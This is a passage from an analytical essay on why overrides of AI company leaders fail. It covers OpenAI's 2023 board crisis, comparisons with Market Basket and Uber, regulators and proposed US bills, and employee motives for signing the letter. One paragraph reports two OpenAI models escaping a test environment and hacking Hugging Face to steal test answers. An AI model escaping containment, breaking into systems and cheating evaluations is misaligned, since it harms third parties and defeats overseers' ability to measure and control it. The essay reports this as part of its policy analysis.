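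Removing the allies is a more likely explanation. The 2014 revolt began with senior managers, and firing the organisers after thousands of people had joined only gave the crowd another grievance. In 2025 the directors removed the allies before a walkout could start, and promised to protect the profit-sharing plan, which answered one of the main fears of 2014. Both steps depended on expecting a revolt, and OpenAI's directors did not expect one.

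It is still unclear whether the suspensions prevented anything. Laster found that the directors' fear of a walkout was rational, but he did not find that one would have happened without the suspensions. The retired executive they consulted expected any attempt to fail. The suspended lieutenants reached employees at more than 25 sites before the court stopped them, but did not start a strike.

### Ownership, money and a less obvious villain

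Ownership is the main rival explanation. Scott Latham, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told The Salem News that Demoulas lacked leverage because he was a minority shareholder. But his side had also been in the minority in 2014, by one percentage point. The larger change was that he could no longer realistically buy control. In 2014 his sisters helped him buy out relatives who were willing to sell. In 2025 those sisters held the majority, and two of them testified that they did not intend to sell the company. Collins had valued the business at $4.8 billion or more, so the sisters' combined stake would have cost Demoulas about $2.9 billion before accounting for debt.

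This explains why a walkout would have been less likely to restore him. It less clearly explains why cashiers and drivers stayed at work, since few of them can have based that decision on who owned the shares. Ownership probably mattered more through the board. The sisters could give the new directors years to prepare and could remove anyone who sided with Demoulas, so the preparation was partly a result of their majority stake.

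Economic conditions offer another explanation. Prince doubted that people struggling with living costs could afford to strike in 2025. The law does not explain the change, because it gave strikers little protection in either year. A walkout to restore an executive falls outside the National Labor Relations Act, as the Cornell labour specialist Kate Bronfenbrenner told WBUR (2014). The 2014 victory might even have encouraged another walkout, since people had seen a revolt succeed and sales recover.

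Customers also found it harder to take sides. One shopper told the Concord Monitor that "good Arthur" against "bad Arthur" had made sense to him in 2014, but he did not know what to think of the sisters. Marketing professor Ian Cross told The Salem News that the dispute had made both sides look bad, and that people were more worried about prices and jobs. Some shoppers stayed away in 2025, but too few for a boycott to take hold. Customers could still lose patience over price rises, for which Valley News suggested new leadership, inflation and tariffs as possible causes.

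All these conditions changed between the two dismissals, and a single company's history is not enough to determine how much each contributed. The evidence supports a modest version of the execution view. Preparation probably helped the 2025 board avoid a walkout, but the board also had loyal majority owners and a workforce that was less willing to fight.

### Uber in 2017

Uber is a closer comparison to OpenAI because its employees did hold equity. Its founder, Travis Kalanick, was on leave after investigations into harassment and the company's culture when five major investors demanded in June 2017 that he resign as chief executive. He resigned but kept his board seat. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for him to return in an operational role, but the board instead hired Dara Khosrowshahi from Expedia that August. The petitioners were a small minority of a workforce of well over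 10,000, and no partner had offered to hire the whole staff. The investors whose money supported the value of Uber employees' shares also wanted Kalanick out, whereas OpenAI's employees had reason to think that investors wanted Altman back. Kalanick's removal followed months of public scandal, so Uber's employees did not have to guess at the reasons, as OpenAI's employees did.

### What OpenAI's board could have copied

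OpenAI's directors could have put their complaints to Altman in writing and set a date for him to respond. If he had ignored them, they would have had specific failures to show the staff. They could also have suspended him with pay while outside lawyers investigated. That would have given him a hearing and let the directors finish their inquiry before they had to defend a final decision. They could have asked Mira Murati in advance whether she would support the decision publicly, and hired people to handle the press.

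OpenAI's directors might also have planned for Greg Brockman's opposition instead of expecting him to stay on as president. Suspending allies, as Market Basket did, would have been riskier, though. OpenAI could not replace the senior researchers who resigned on the day of the dismissal as easily as a supermarket can promote another operations manager. Suspending them might have started the exodus the board needed to prevent.

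Market Basket's directors had other advantages that OpenAI's directors could not have obtained. They could promise that profit-sharing would continue because the company paid for it, but OpenAI's directors could not guarantee that outside investors would go ahead with buying employees' shares. Also, no competitor offered to hire all of Market Basket's staff and let them carry on much the same work together, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's.

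OpenAI's board also had less freedom to give a warning. Demoulas saw the directors' complaints nine months before his suspension, but he held 28% of the shares, too few to change the board. Altman sat on a board with three vacant seats and had a say in who filled them. The four directors who opposed him could have lost their majority if he had learned of their plans and won over one of them, or if the board had agreed on new members. A slower and more open process would have looked fairer to the staff, but it might have ended without a vote. A board that must stop an imminent release because of a newly discovered danger also cannot spend nine months building its case.

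## The view that only public authority can make an override hold

The fourth explanation of reversals is that private overseers are too weak whatever they do, and that a safety override lasts only if a government backs it. This view starts from the fact that directors, however well they prepare, cannot stop a dissatisfied employee from going to work for someone else. Two of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman argued for it after they lost their seats.

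### What Toner and McCauley concluded

Six months after leaving OpenAI's board, Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and urged governments to start building effective regulation at once. They argued that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI, because a nonprofit with a public mission had stayed in charge after the business took outside money. Perrigo (2024), in *Helen Toner*, quotes their prediction that without external oversight, this kind of self-regulation "will end up unenforceable", even with the best intentions.

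OpenAI was not clearly the company where board oversight was most likely to work, so its failure is weaker evidence against oversight at other companies. Its board had three empty seats and no successor who would defend its decision, so a stronger board might have done better. The two authors also had a reason to blame the structure rather than their own handling of it. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the reversal, publicly rejected Toner's account.

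In 2024 Toner did not endorse a particular bill, but told Perrigo she hoped governments would try different rules and adjust them. Two years later her proposals were more specific. *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026) responds to an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to their test. The public found out only because both companies chose to disclose it. According to Toner, no existing policy would have required them to tell even a government agency.

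She wants companies to repeat their pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models they use internally. In the longer run, she suggests borrowing from other industries. Large banks have resident examiners, regulators who work inside the bank's offices, and companies in several industries must report incidents.

These proposals address a weakness that a regulator would share with OpenAI's old board, which is knowing too little about the company's work. Toner and her colleagues learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and a government agency would be even further from the work. Aghion and Tirole's model gives a rough idea of how much examiners might help. If examiners raised an overseer's chance of being well informed from 20% to 60%, while management remained informed 90% of the time, management's proposals would prevail in 36% of cases instead of 72%.

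### Why a common rule weakens the threat to leave

Employees who dislike a board's decision can join a competitor that the board does not control, but changing employers does not let them escape a law that the competitor must also obey.

Suppose a board cancels a new model, and an engineer's shares fall in value from $2 million to $1 million. A competitor that can release a similar model offers the engineer shares worth $1.8 million. The engineer would gain $800,000 by leaving, so a threat to leave is believable. If instead a regulator forbids every company to release such a model, the engineer's shares still fall to $1 million, but the competitor cannot profit from the model either and has little reason to offer more than that. The same applies to suppliers. Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff a place to continue their work because the board's decision did not bind Microsoft.

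A common rule would also meet Fried and Reiter's objection that competitors rush to take up whatever a cautious company abandons.

The argument has limits. Engineers could still move to a country without the rule, and a company that loses money because of a rule can lobby to repeal it. A regulator might also block one company's model because its safeguards had failed, while a competitor with better safeguards carried on. Staff could then leave for the competitor, which would hurt the first company, but the public would lose little because the engineers would now be working under better safeguards.

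The argument applies much better to halting a product than to dismissing a leader. OpenAI's directors removed Altman because they no longer trusted what he told them, and a ban on dangerous models would not have resolved that distrust. A legal duty to report might have helped them indirectly. If the law had required OpenAI to report releases such as the undisclosed GPT-4 test in India, the directors could have shown the staff a specific breach instead of one sentence about candour.

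The word "only" is also too strong. Market Basket's board kept its chief executive out for almost eleven months before a court confirmed the decision. The Ben & Jerry's directors, by their own account, saved a factory in Vermont without government help.

### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plans

OpenAI provides the best evidence that officials can succeed where a board failed. In 2024 the company planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review that October and coordinated it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control.

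The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this change to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. The department was describing its own success, and OpenAI was under other pressure, including Elon Musk's lawsuit. But OpenAI plainly thought it needed the officials' consent. It negotiated with them for months and completed a revised reorganisation in October 2025 only after both had agreed not to object.

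They had this influence because the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business is a charity. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to help, and in OpenAI's case Jennings's office described those people as "all of humanity". A California statute gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable assets. It also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, so OpenAI could not avoid supervision just by moving its headquarters.

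In return for not objecting, the officials secured terms that keep the nonprofit in control and preserve its safety committee's power to halt a release. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out how Bonta can follow up. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles any dispute about it. The nonprofit has to give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these changes:

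- a change of control of the business
- a new mission for the business
- a material reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights, including its sole right to appoint the business's directors
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The 21 days do not start until Bonta has all the material facts. His office can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Senior executives must also be available to meet with the office every quarter.

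Being notified of a proposed change does not give Bonta the power to block it, however. If he objected, he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop the change or ask a judge to stop it. Nothing in the memorandum lets him halt a model, dismiss an executive or tell the safety committee what to do. It reserves all his legal rights but does not oblige him to use them, and a successor with other priorities could choose not to.

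The terms also depend on a nonprofit board that is willing to act. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but the reversal of that decision supports his point.

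OpenAI's staff did not revolt against the officials as they had against the board, but the officials had not removed a leader or stopped a product, and the company was still able to reorganise. The episode also did not test whether a rule that applies to every company would keep staff from leaving, because the two officials' authority rests on OpenAI's nonprofit, which is still a charity. They have no comparable authority over competitors without a nonprofit, so OpenAI's engineers could still leave for one of those if the safety committee halted a model.

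### Why private lawsuits have achieved less

Musk's lawsuit was a private attempt to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose. He lost on 18 May 2026 because he sued too late, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed that purpose. The case put a great deal of evidence on the public record but did not change who controls the company. The former Ben & Jerry's directors also sued, and they lost most of their claims before trial, largely because a judge found they had no right to sue on the company's behalf.

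An attorney general avoids both problems in a case like OpenAI's. Attorneys general have the right to represent the beneficiaries by virtue of their office, and advance notice lets them object while a deal is still a proposal.

A commentary published in Fortune (2026) on the day Musk lost argues that no court could have solved the underlying problem. It says that OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company to a public benefit corporation, and that each form collapsed because the company needed so much capital. "Collapsed" is too strong for the present form, since the nonprofit still appoints the directors. But AI would have been just as expensive to develop if Musk had won, and OpenAI would still have had to keep investors willing to pay for it.

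### What public bodies can do now

The European Union has the clearest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These rules apply to whatever a company sells in Europe, so it could not avoid them by moving staff abroad. It could still give up its European customers and carry on elsewhere. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission could act on something like the Hugging Face hack.

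The United States has no comparable statute. Toner writes that the White House has in practice begun to require safety tests before companies release their most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has also given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would give the government firmer powers. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences between the bills, and Targeted News Service carries the sponsors' announcements of the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts.

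| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised version of an earlier bill | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
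| Safety requirements | No binding federal standards | Government approval before release | Government standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Toner proposed, because it covers internal use and places evaluators inside companies. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would also impose civil penalties and give the government emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

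An order to stop has little effect if nobody can carry it out. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems.

### Delay, lobbying and lack of staff

Governments are slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Hashim and colleagues note that even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would take 18 months to come into effect, although the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. Jennings's review of OpenAI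 lasted more than a year.

IAI's *We need to democratize AI* draws the opposite lesson from Altman's dismissal. It calls state regulation "sluggish" and puts more hope in company boards that can better claim to represent humanity than the four directors who removed him and barely explained why. Employees might have found it harder to dismiss such a board as unqualified, but they could still have left for Microsoft.

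A regulator also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a federal requirement to test models before release is binding only to the extent that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the people and tools to keep up. Because there are about five leading developers to watch, the institute suggests that having the government test models could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's approach over the other two bills', provided Congress pays for the evaluators.

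Lobbying is harder to guard against, because the companies know most about the technology and want a say in the rules. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. Such appeals may be sincere, but several experts in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) think Anthropic and OpenAI are also seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic's draft bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

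Giving one agency that much control recreates the problem of the weak overseer in another form. A common rule works because nobody can escape it, but if the companies win over the agency that applies it, the public has no other overseer to turn to. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, made a related objection to an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act. He called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted state AI laws. The three current bills leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could still act if the federal government did not.

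A commentary in Lawfare warns against giving up on internal overseers. Companies had opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed in 2024, by promising to regulate themselves. If they meant it, the commentary argues, they should do more to protect the people responsible for the mission from the profit motive and the company's hierarchy. Until Congress acts, only internal overseers will have any power over some decisions. A regulator would still need people inside the company willing to tell it what is going on.

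### When the government wants less caution

Public authorities can also push a company to loosen its safety limits. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Trump administration responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. A report by AIChief, drawing on an interview in The Verge, contrasts Anthropic's position with OpenAI's deal with the department and describes Anthropic as waiting for a court to decide whether to block the designation. Senator Schiff called the government's treatment of the company an attempt to "kill" it. *Schiff steps into AI guardrail fight* (2026) shows that the standoff was continuing in mid-March.

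This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a government to have the last word on safety. An administration with the power to block dangerous models might also use it to punish a company for being too careful. The three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department rather than the defence department, but both answer to the same president. Courts could offer some protection, as Anthropic hoped, though a company may lose customers while it waits for a ruling.

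The dispute also shows why a limit set by a private company is fragile. A customer that dislikes one company's conditions can buy from a competitor, much as an employee can leave to work for one. *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) describes a bill that would restrict the customer by writing safeguards on AI-assisted lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance into law. If Congress passed it, the defence department would have to respect those limits whichever company supplied the model.

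Corporate form does little to explain why the two companies acted differently, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both public benefit corporations. More likely, Anthropic's leaders cared enough about these two limits to risk losing a large customer and fighting the government. The company's legal form may have made it easier to refuse, but did not require them to.

Anthropic's own management made the decision to refuse, so the refusal was not an override and does not show that choosing leaders with strong convictions matters more than designing a board or passing a law. An overseer needs the power to override leaders when they do not share its concern, and their conviction then works against the overseer.

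## Why employees sign: money, loyalty, missing reasons or pressure from colleagues

The four explanations of reversals differ on why employees resist an override. In the superstakeholder theory, they are protecting their equity. Fried and Reiter, and critics of how OpenAI's board prepared, put more weight on provocation, such as dismissing a leader without saying why. The case for public authority hardly depends on motive, because employees gain less by leaving when the same rule binds every employer. A private board cannot make such a rule, so it needs to know why its staff are resisting. For example, a promise to buy employees' shares will not calm people who are angry that the board gave no reasons.

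By the end of Monday 20 November 2023, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed the letter against the board, according to people who spoke to The Irish Times (*OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*). Any motive that nearly everyone shared could explain a count that high. The order and speed of signing would be better evidence of why people signed, as would knowing what could have made them hold back.

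| Main motive | Who signs first | How fast | What would change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | People with the most equity to sell | As soon as a sale looks doubtful | A guaranteed buyer |
| Loyalty | People who worked closely with the leader | At once, before anyone offers them another job | A successor they trust, or proof that the leader had deceived them |
| Missing reasons | People with no special stake, including some who doubt the leader | After waiting in vain for an explanation | Specific evidence |
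| Pressure from colleagues | A few senior people, then nearly everyone else | Slowly, then in a rush | A confidential vote |

### The share sale that was about to close

When the board dismissed Altman, employees were a few weeks away from selling some of their equity in a tender offer led by Thrive Capital. Clark, in *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares*, reported that the offer would value OpenAI at $80 billion or more. By November, press reports put the figure at about $86 billion. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that the offer was due to end at the beginning of December, that the buyers had not yet sent the money, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

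OpenAI was valued at $29 billion a year before the sale closed, so a price of $80 billion was a rise of about 176%. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the rise as "nearly 300%", perhaps because $80 billion is 276% of $29 billion. At $86 billion, the rise would be 197%.

The prospects for the share sale rose and fell with Altman's chances of returning. By Saturday 18 November, three former employees who had planned to take part told The Information that they expected no sale or a lower price. That night the sale looked safe again, as staff worked to bring Altman and Brockman back. After Altman's reinstatement, a person familiar with the deal told The Information that it was back on track and that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. Spread evenly over 770 employees, $1 billion is about $1.3 million each, although former employees and existing investors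 could also sell.

These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, but several outlets described the same sale and Thrive later completed it. The report that investors might write off their holdings has less support. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* attributes it to one person familiar with the discussions, and adds that the move seemed designed to make the board resign. Writing a stake down to zero changes only the investor's own books, but it would have made raising money harder for OpenAI, so even the rumour could have frightened employees whose wealth was in its equity.

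### What a reversal was worth to one employee

A hypothetical employee plans to sell $2 million of units in the tender offer, and the cash depends on whether the board's decision stands.

| Outcome | Cash from the sale | Extra cash if the board reversed its decision |
|---|---|---|
| The removal stands and the buyer cancels | $0 | $2 million |
| The removal stands, but a prearranged buyer pays half the price | $1 million | $1 million |
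| The board reverses the removal and the sale goes ahead | $2 million | None |

In the first case the employee still owns the units, and their value may recover. If OpenAI's value only fell back to $29 billion, the units would be worth about $674,000 on paper. But the employee would have no buyer and wouldn't know when the next chance to sell would come.

A prearranged buyer halves employees' financial reason to resist. But that buyer would have to promise about $500 million to cover half of a $1 billion sale, and would be buying into a company in crisis. The board would also have to tell the buyer its plans and risk a leak.

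If the board had waited until the sale closed, employees would have received their cash at no cost to the board. But the investors would have paid a price based on Altman's leadership while the directors secretly planned to end it, and those investors might well have sued. The directors also risked losing their majority if they waited.

Neither approach would have removed most of the money at stake. Brad Lightcap estimated that replacing employees' equity at Microsoft would cost $25 billion, 25 times the $1 billion sale, though a few very large holdings account for part of that estimate. An employee who had already sold everything the tender offer allowed could still have owned a lot of OpenAI equity.

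### Why money alone does not produce a signature

The money gives an employee a reason to want a reversal, but it doesn't explain why they would sign. If the board gives in, they collect the $2 million whether or not they signed. If one more signature raises the chance of a reversal by one in 10,000, signing is worth $200 to this employee, who might reasonably leave it to others. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

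The shareholders in Hart and Zingales's takeover example also know that one person's decision changes almost nothing. They sell anyway because the bidder pays each of them to, whereas nobody paid OpenAI's employees to sign.

Signing was also easy, since it committed nobody to resign and several hundred colleagues shared the risk of annoying the board. Even a weak motive could therefore be enough, such as irritation, friendship or a wish not to be the only person on the team who had not signed. This makes the 747 signatures poor evidence of strong feeling of any kind. Resignations would have been much better evidence, but the board gave in before many people had to decide whether to resign.

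Money is a better explanation of why some people organised the letter. Someone with $50 million in equity and enough influence to bring in 100 colleagues might raise the chance of a reversal by five percentage points, which would be worth $2.5 million to them. Investors had a similar reason to help. Shontell wrote that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter, but gave no source. Even if she was right, employees still had to decide whether to sign.

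### How one signature leads to another

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter models decisions that depend on what other people do. He gives each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

His standard example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 starts alone by breaking a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

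If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet an observer would call one a violent mob and the other a group of peaceful citizens with one troublemaker. Inferring what people want from how many of them act is therefore risky.

For the same reason, 97% support for a letter does not mean that 97% of employees would have wanted Altman back if each had decided alone. The result could have depended on who signed first. In Granovetter's second crowd, the missing second person would not have mattered if ten others had acted together at the start. Murati's name headed the letter, and Sutskever signed on Monday. Show notes for Farnam Street's podcast episode *Greg Brockman* describe Sutskever's public change of mind as the moment that "changed everything".

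The letter also gathered signatures quickly. OpenAI employee Lilian Weng put the count at about 650 that Monday, according to The Decoder (2023), which soon updated the figure to 730. Employees may have signed because their colleagues had, but the count could also have risen this fast if several hundred angry people read the letter the same morning and decided independently.

*Threshold models of social influence* (2009), a survey of this research, mentions that people may follow others into a cause because they want to belong or because they take the number of participants as a sign that it will succeed. At OpenAI, equity was another reason. If 700 people left for Microsoft, the equity units of the 70 who stayed might be worth nothing, so each new signature increased the financial risk of staying. An employee who cared only about money might therefore have ignored the letter at 50 names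 and signed it at 500.

The economist Timur Kuran adds that people often hide what they really want. In his account of political uprisings, publicly supporting the side that appears to be winning brings approval and safety and avoids the discomfort of standing out. A government that most people privately dislike can therefore seem secure for years, then collapse once a few visible defections make opposition safer. Afterwards, the few people who preferred the old government have reason to hide that preference.

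This may help to explain how the board misjudged the staff. Before the dismissal, senior people had complained about Altman to the directors in private but had not repeated the complaints to their teams. Some of them then supported him in public. If Kuran is right, the private complaints may have made OpenAI's staff seem more willing to lose Altman than they were, and the letter may have overstated how much they wanted him back.

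Cascade models are easy to apply too widely. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complains that popular claims that Twitter caused revolutions lost important parts of Granovetter's work. Nobody can observe a threshold directly, and thresholds can be chosen afterwards to fit almost any result. The models show that social pressure could have produced the letter from modest support, but only evidence from OpenAI can show whether it did.

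### What non-signers have said about pressure

Leopold Aschenbrenner has given the most detailed account of any named non-signer. He worked on Superalignment, a team researching how to control AI systems more capable than people. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he had not signed "despite pressure to do so", but he did not describe the pressure or say who applied it. He said the two most senior people who refused were "Andrej and Jan", evidently the researchers Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike. Leike co-led Aschenbrenner's team, so at least two of the few holdouts worked on safety.

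By Monday, Aschenbrenner thought the directors should probably resign because they had lost too much of the staff's trust, but he objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace them. The number of signatures may therefore understate how many people wanted the directors gone.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner several months later and told employees that he had leaked information. He disputes this, and says that he had only shared a planning document with three outside researchers for comment and that this was normal at the time. He also says a company lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI and what he had been doing during the board crisis. If so, the company still cared in 2024 which side people had taken. But he had other disputes with management, including one over a security memo he sent to directors, so his dismissal does not show that OpenAI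 punished people for not signing.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, finds it suspicious that so many non-signers had left within six months. But people who disagree with a company's leaders are also more likely to leave by choice, and there were so few non-signers that a handful of departures is a large percentage.

There may be few such accounts because former employees risked losing money by speaking. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees who criticised the company could lose their equity. Altman apologised and said he had not known, although leaked documents suggested he had signed papers containing such terms. Aschenbrenner could speak freely because he had refused to sign an agreement, giving up equity worth close to $1 million. People who needed the money more, or felt less strongly, would have been more likely to keep quiet.

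Fear of speaking may have outlasted those agreements. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its oversight committees. They said in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's messages about the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for speaking out. Their letter is about events three years after the revolt, but it is a reason to be careful with anything OpenAI's employees say about their leaders under their own names.

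Sutskever may have faced pressure too. Anonymous sources familiar with the situation told The Irish Times that employees had pushed him increasingly hard over the weekend to change sides, but Sutskever gave a different reason under oath.

### Signers who already knew the board's reasons

Sutskever said he signed to save OpenAI. He owned the same equity on Thursday, when he agreed to dismiss Altman, as on Monday, when he signed to bring him back, so the size of his stake cannot explain why he changed his mind. Wang reports that he told the court in 2026 the stake was worth about $7 billion. His estimate of whether OpenAI would survive had changed. But the collapse he feared would have wiped out both his fortune and his life's work, so his testimony doesn't show how much each mattered to his decision. Most signers' motives are hard to separate for the same reason, because signing could protect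 their money, their friends' jobs and the research they believed in.

Sutskever's and Murati's signatures also count against the view that people signed because the board gave no reasons. Both had supplied much of the case against Altman and signed anyway. Knowing the evidence did not stop them, so sharing it might not have stopped other employees.

The other employees had only the board's single sentence about candour and Lightcap's memo, which attributed Altman's removal to a "breakdown in communication". Fortune (2023) quotes Lightcap telling them that they were probably feeling "confusion, sadness, and perhaps some fear". Lightcap also told them that safety was not the reason for the removal, so anyone who would have accepted it on safety grounds had been given no such reason to.

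The signers also accused the directors of "negotiating in bad faith", as ThePrint's *Over 500 employees threaten to resign from OpenAI* reports. That complaint was about the board's behavior over the weekend, so explaining Altman's dismissal earlier would not have answered it. By his own account, Aschenbrenner had also lost confidence in the directors by Monday, although he was worried about safety and, as a recent recruit, had no vested equity yet. The board's conduct is a better explanation of his view than money or admiration for Altman.

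Loyalty to Altman is most plausible as a motive for Brockman and the three researchers who resigned on the first day, because they had little time to wait for reasons or see what colleagues would do. Murati wanted Altman to stay although she did not fully trust him. Employees can therefore demand a leader's return without much personal loyalty to him, and even if a board persuades them that he is untrustworthy, they may still believe they need him.

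### What the job offers changed

Employees soon had several places to go. On Friday night Altman and Brockman were already discussing which colleagues to invite to a new company, according to anonymous sources in a New York Times report that Fortune summarised. Microsoft announced its offer on Sunday. On Monday Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay, and an investor told The Irish Times that competitors were "crawling all over" the staff.

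An offer like Microsoft's makes a threat to resign less costly. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance of having to resign, and that leaving would mean losing $1 million in equity. Signing then has an expected cost of $200,000. If a new employer will replace 90% of the equity, the expected cost falls to $20,000. The employee can become much more willing to sign even if their opinion of the board stays the same.

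In Granovetter's terms, the offer lowers people's thresholds. In the crowd where only one person rioted, the next two people each had a threshold of 2. If joining in becomes a little easier and everyone's threshold falls by one, those two will follow the first person, and the other 97 will follow them. A job offer could therefore turn scattered discontent into near-unanimity without changing anyone's opinion of the board.

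Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She said it also changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She had a reason to stress outside pressure, since it makes the board's retreat easier to defend, but Nadella's testimony is consistent with hers. He said he made the offer because employees were already planning to leave in large numbers and he did not want other companies to recruit them. In his account, the offer gave employees who were already discontented a place to go.

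Employees on work visas may have had the most to gain from signing. A US visa such as the H-1B ties a worker to a sponsoring employer, and someone who loses the job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Such a person would have feared both the collapse of OpenAI and resigning without a new job. Microsoft could have reduced both dangers by sponsoring them. It is impossible to say how much this mattered without figures on how many signers held these visas.

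### How to tell the motives apart

The most useful evidence would be a record of when each person signed and how much equity they could sell. If money was decisive, people with large holdings should have signed earlier than colleagues on the same team with small ones. The best comparison would be between employees who joined a few weeks apart, on either side of the cut-off for taking part in the tender offer. They would have had similar jobs and friends, but only one group could have sold equity in the offer.

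The same record could also show whether people signed under pressure from colleagues. If they tended to sign within minutes of their managers, regardless of their stake in the company, rank mattered more than money. Teams whose managers refused to sign would be especially informative. OpenAI knows how large each employee's stake was, and whoever collected the names may still know when each one came in, but neither has published this information.

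A confidential survey could ask signers about their reasons, but they may not trust their employer's promise of confidentiality. A list experiment would let them answer without revealing their individual reasons. Half of the signers, chosen at random, would see four harmless statements and report only how many were true of them. The other half would see the same four plus a fifth, such as "I signed mainly because my colleagues had." If the first group averaged 1.9 true statements and the second 2.3, about 40% of signers would agree with the fifth, and nobody would know which ones. With roughly 385 people in each half, the estimate could easily be wrong by 14 percentage points, but it would still be accurate enough to show whether only a few signers or a majority had mainly followed their colleagues.

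OpenAI employees who signed the letter may no longer give reliable accounts of why they did so, because the company's valuation has since risen about tenfold and those who kept their equity have good reason to remember the decision as wise. Researchers could instead ask employees at several AI companies what they would do if their own board dismissed the chief executive. Each person would read a version of the scenario that randomly varied whether the board gave evidence, whether a buyer had guaranteed their shares, whether a competitor had offered them jobs, and how many colleagues had already signed a similar letter. Survey answers are an imperfect guide to what people would do in a crisis, but they would at least show which of these factors most affected what people said they would do.

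## Whether company charters can protect an override: OpenAI and Anthropic today

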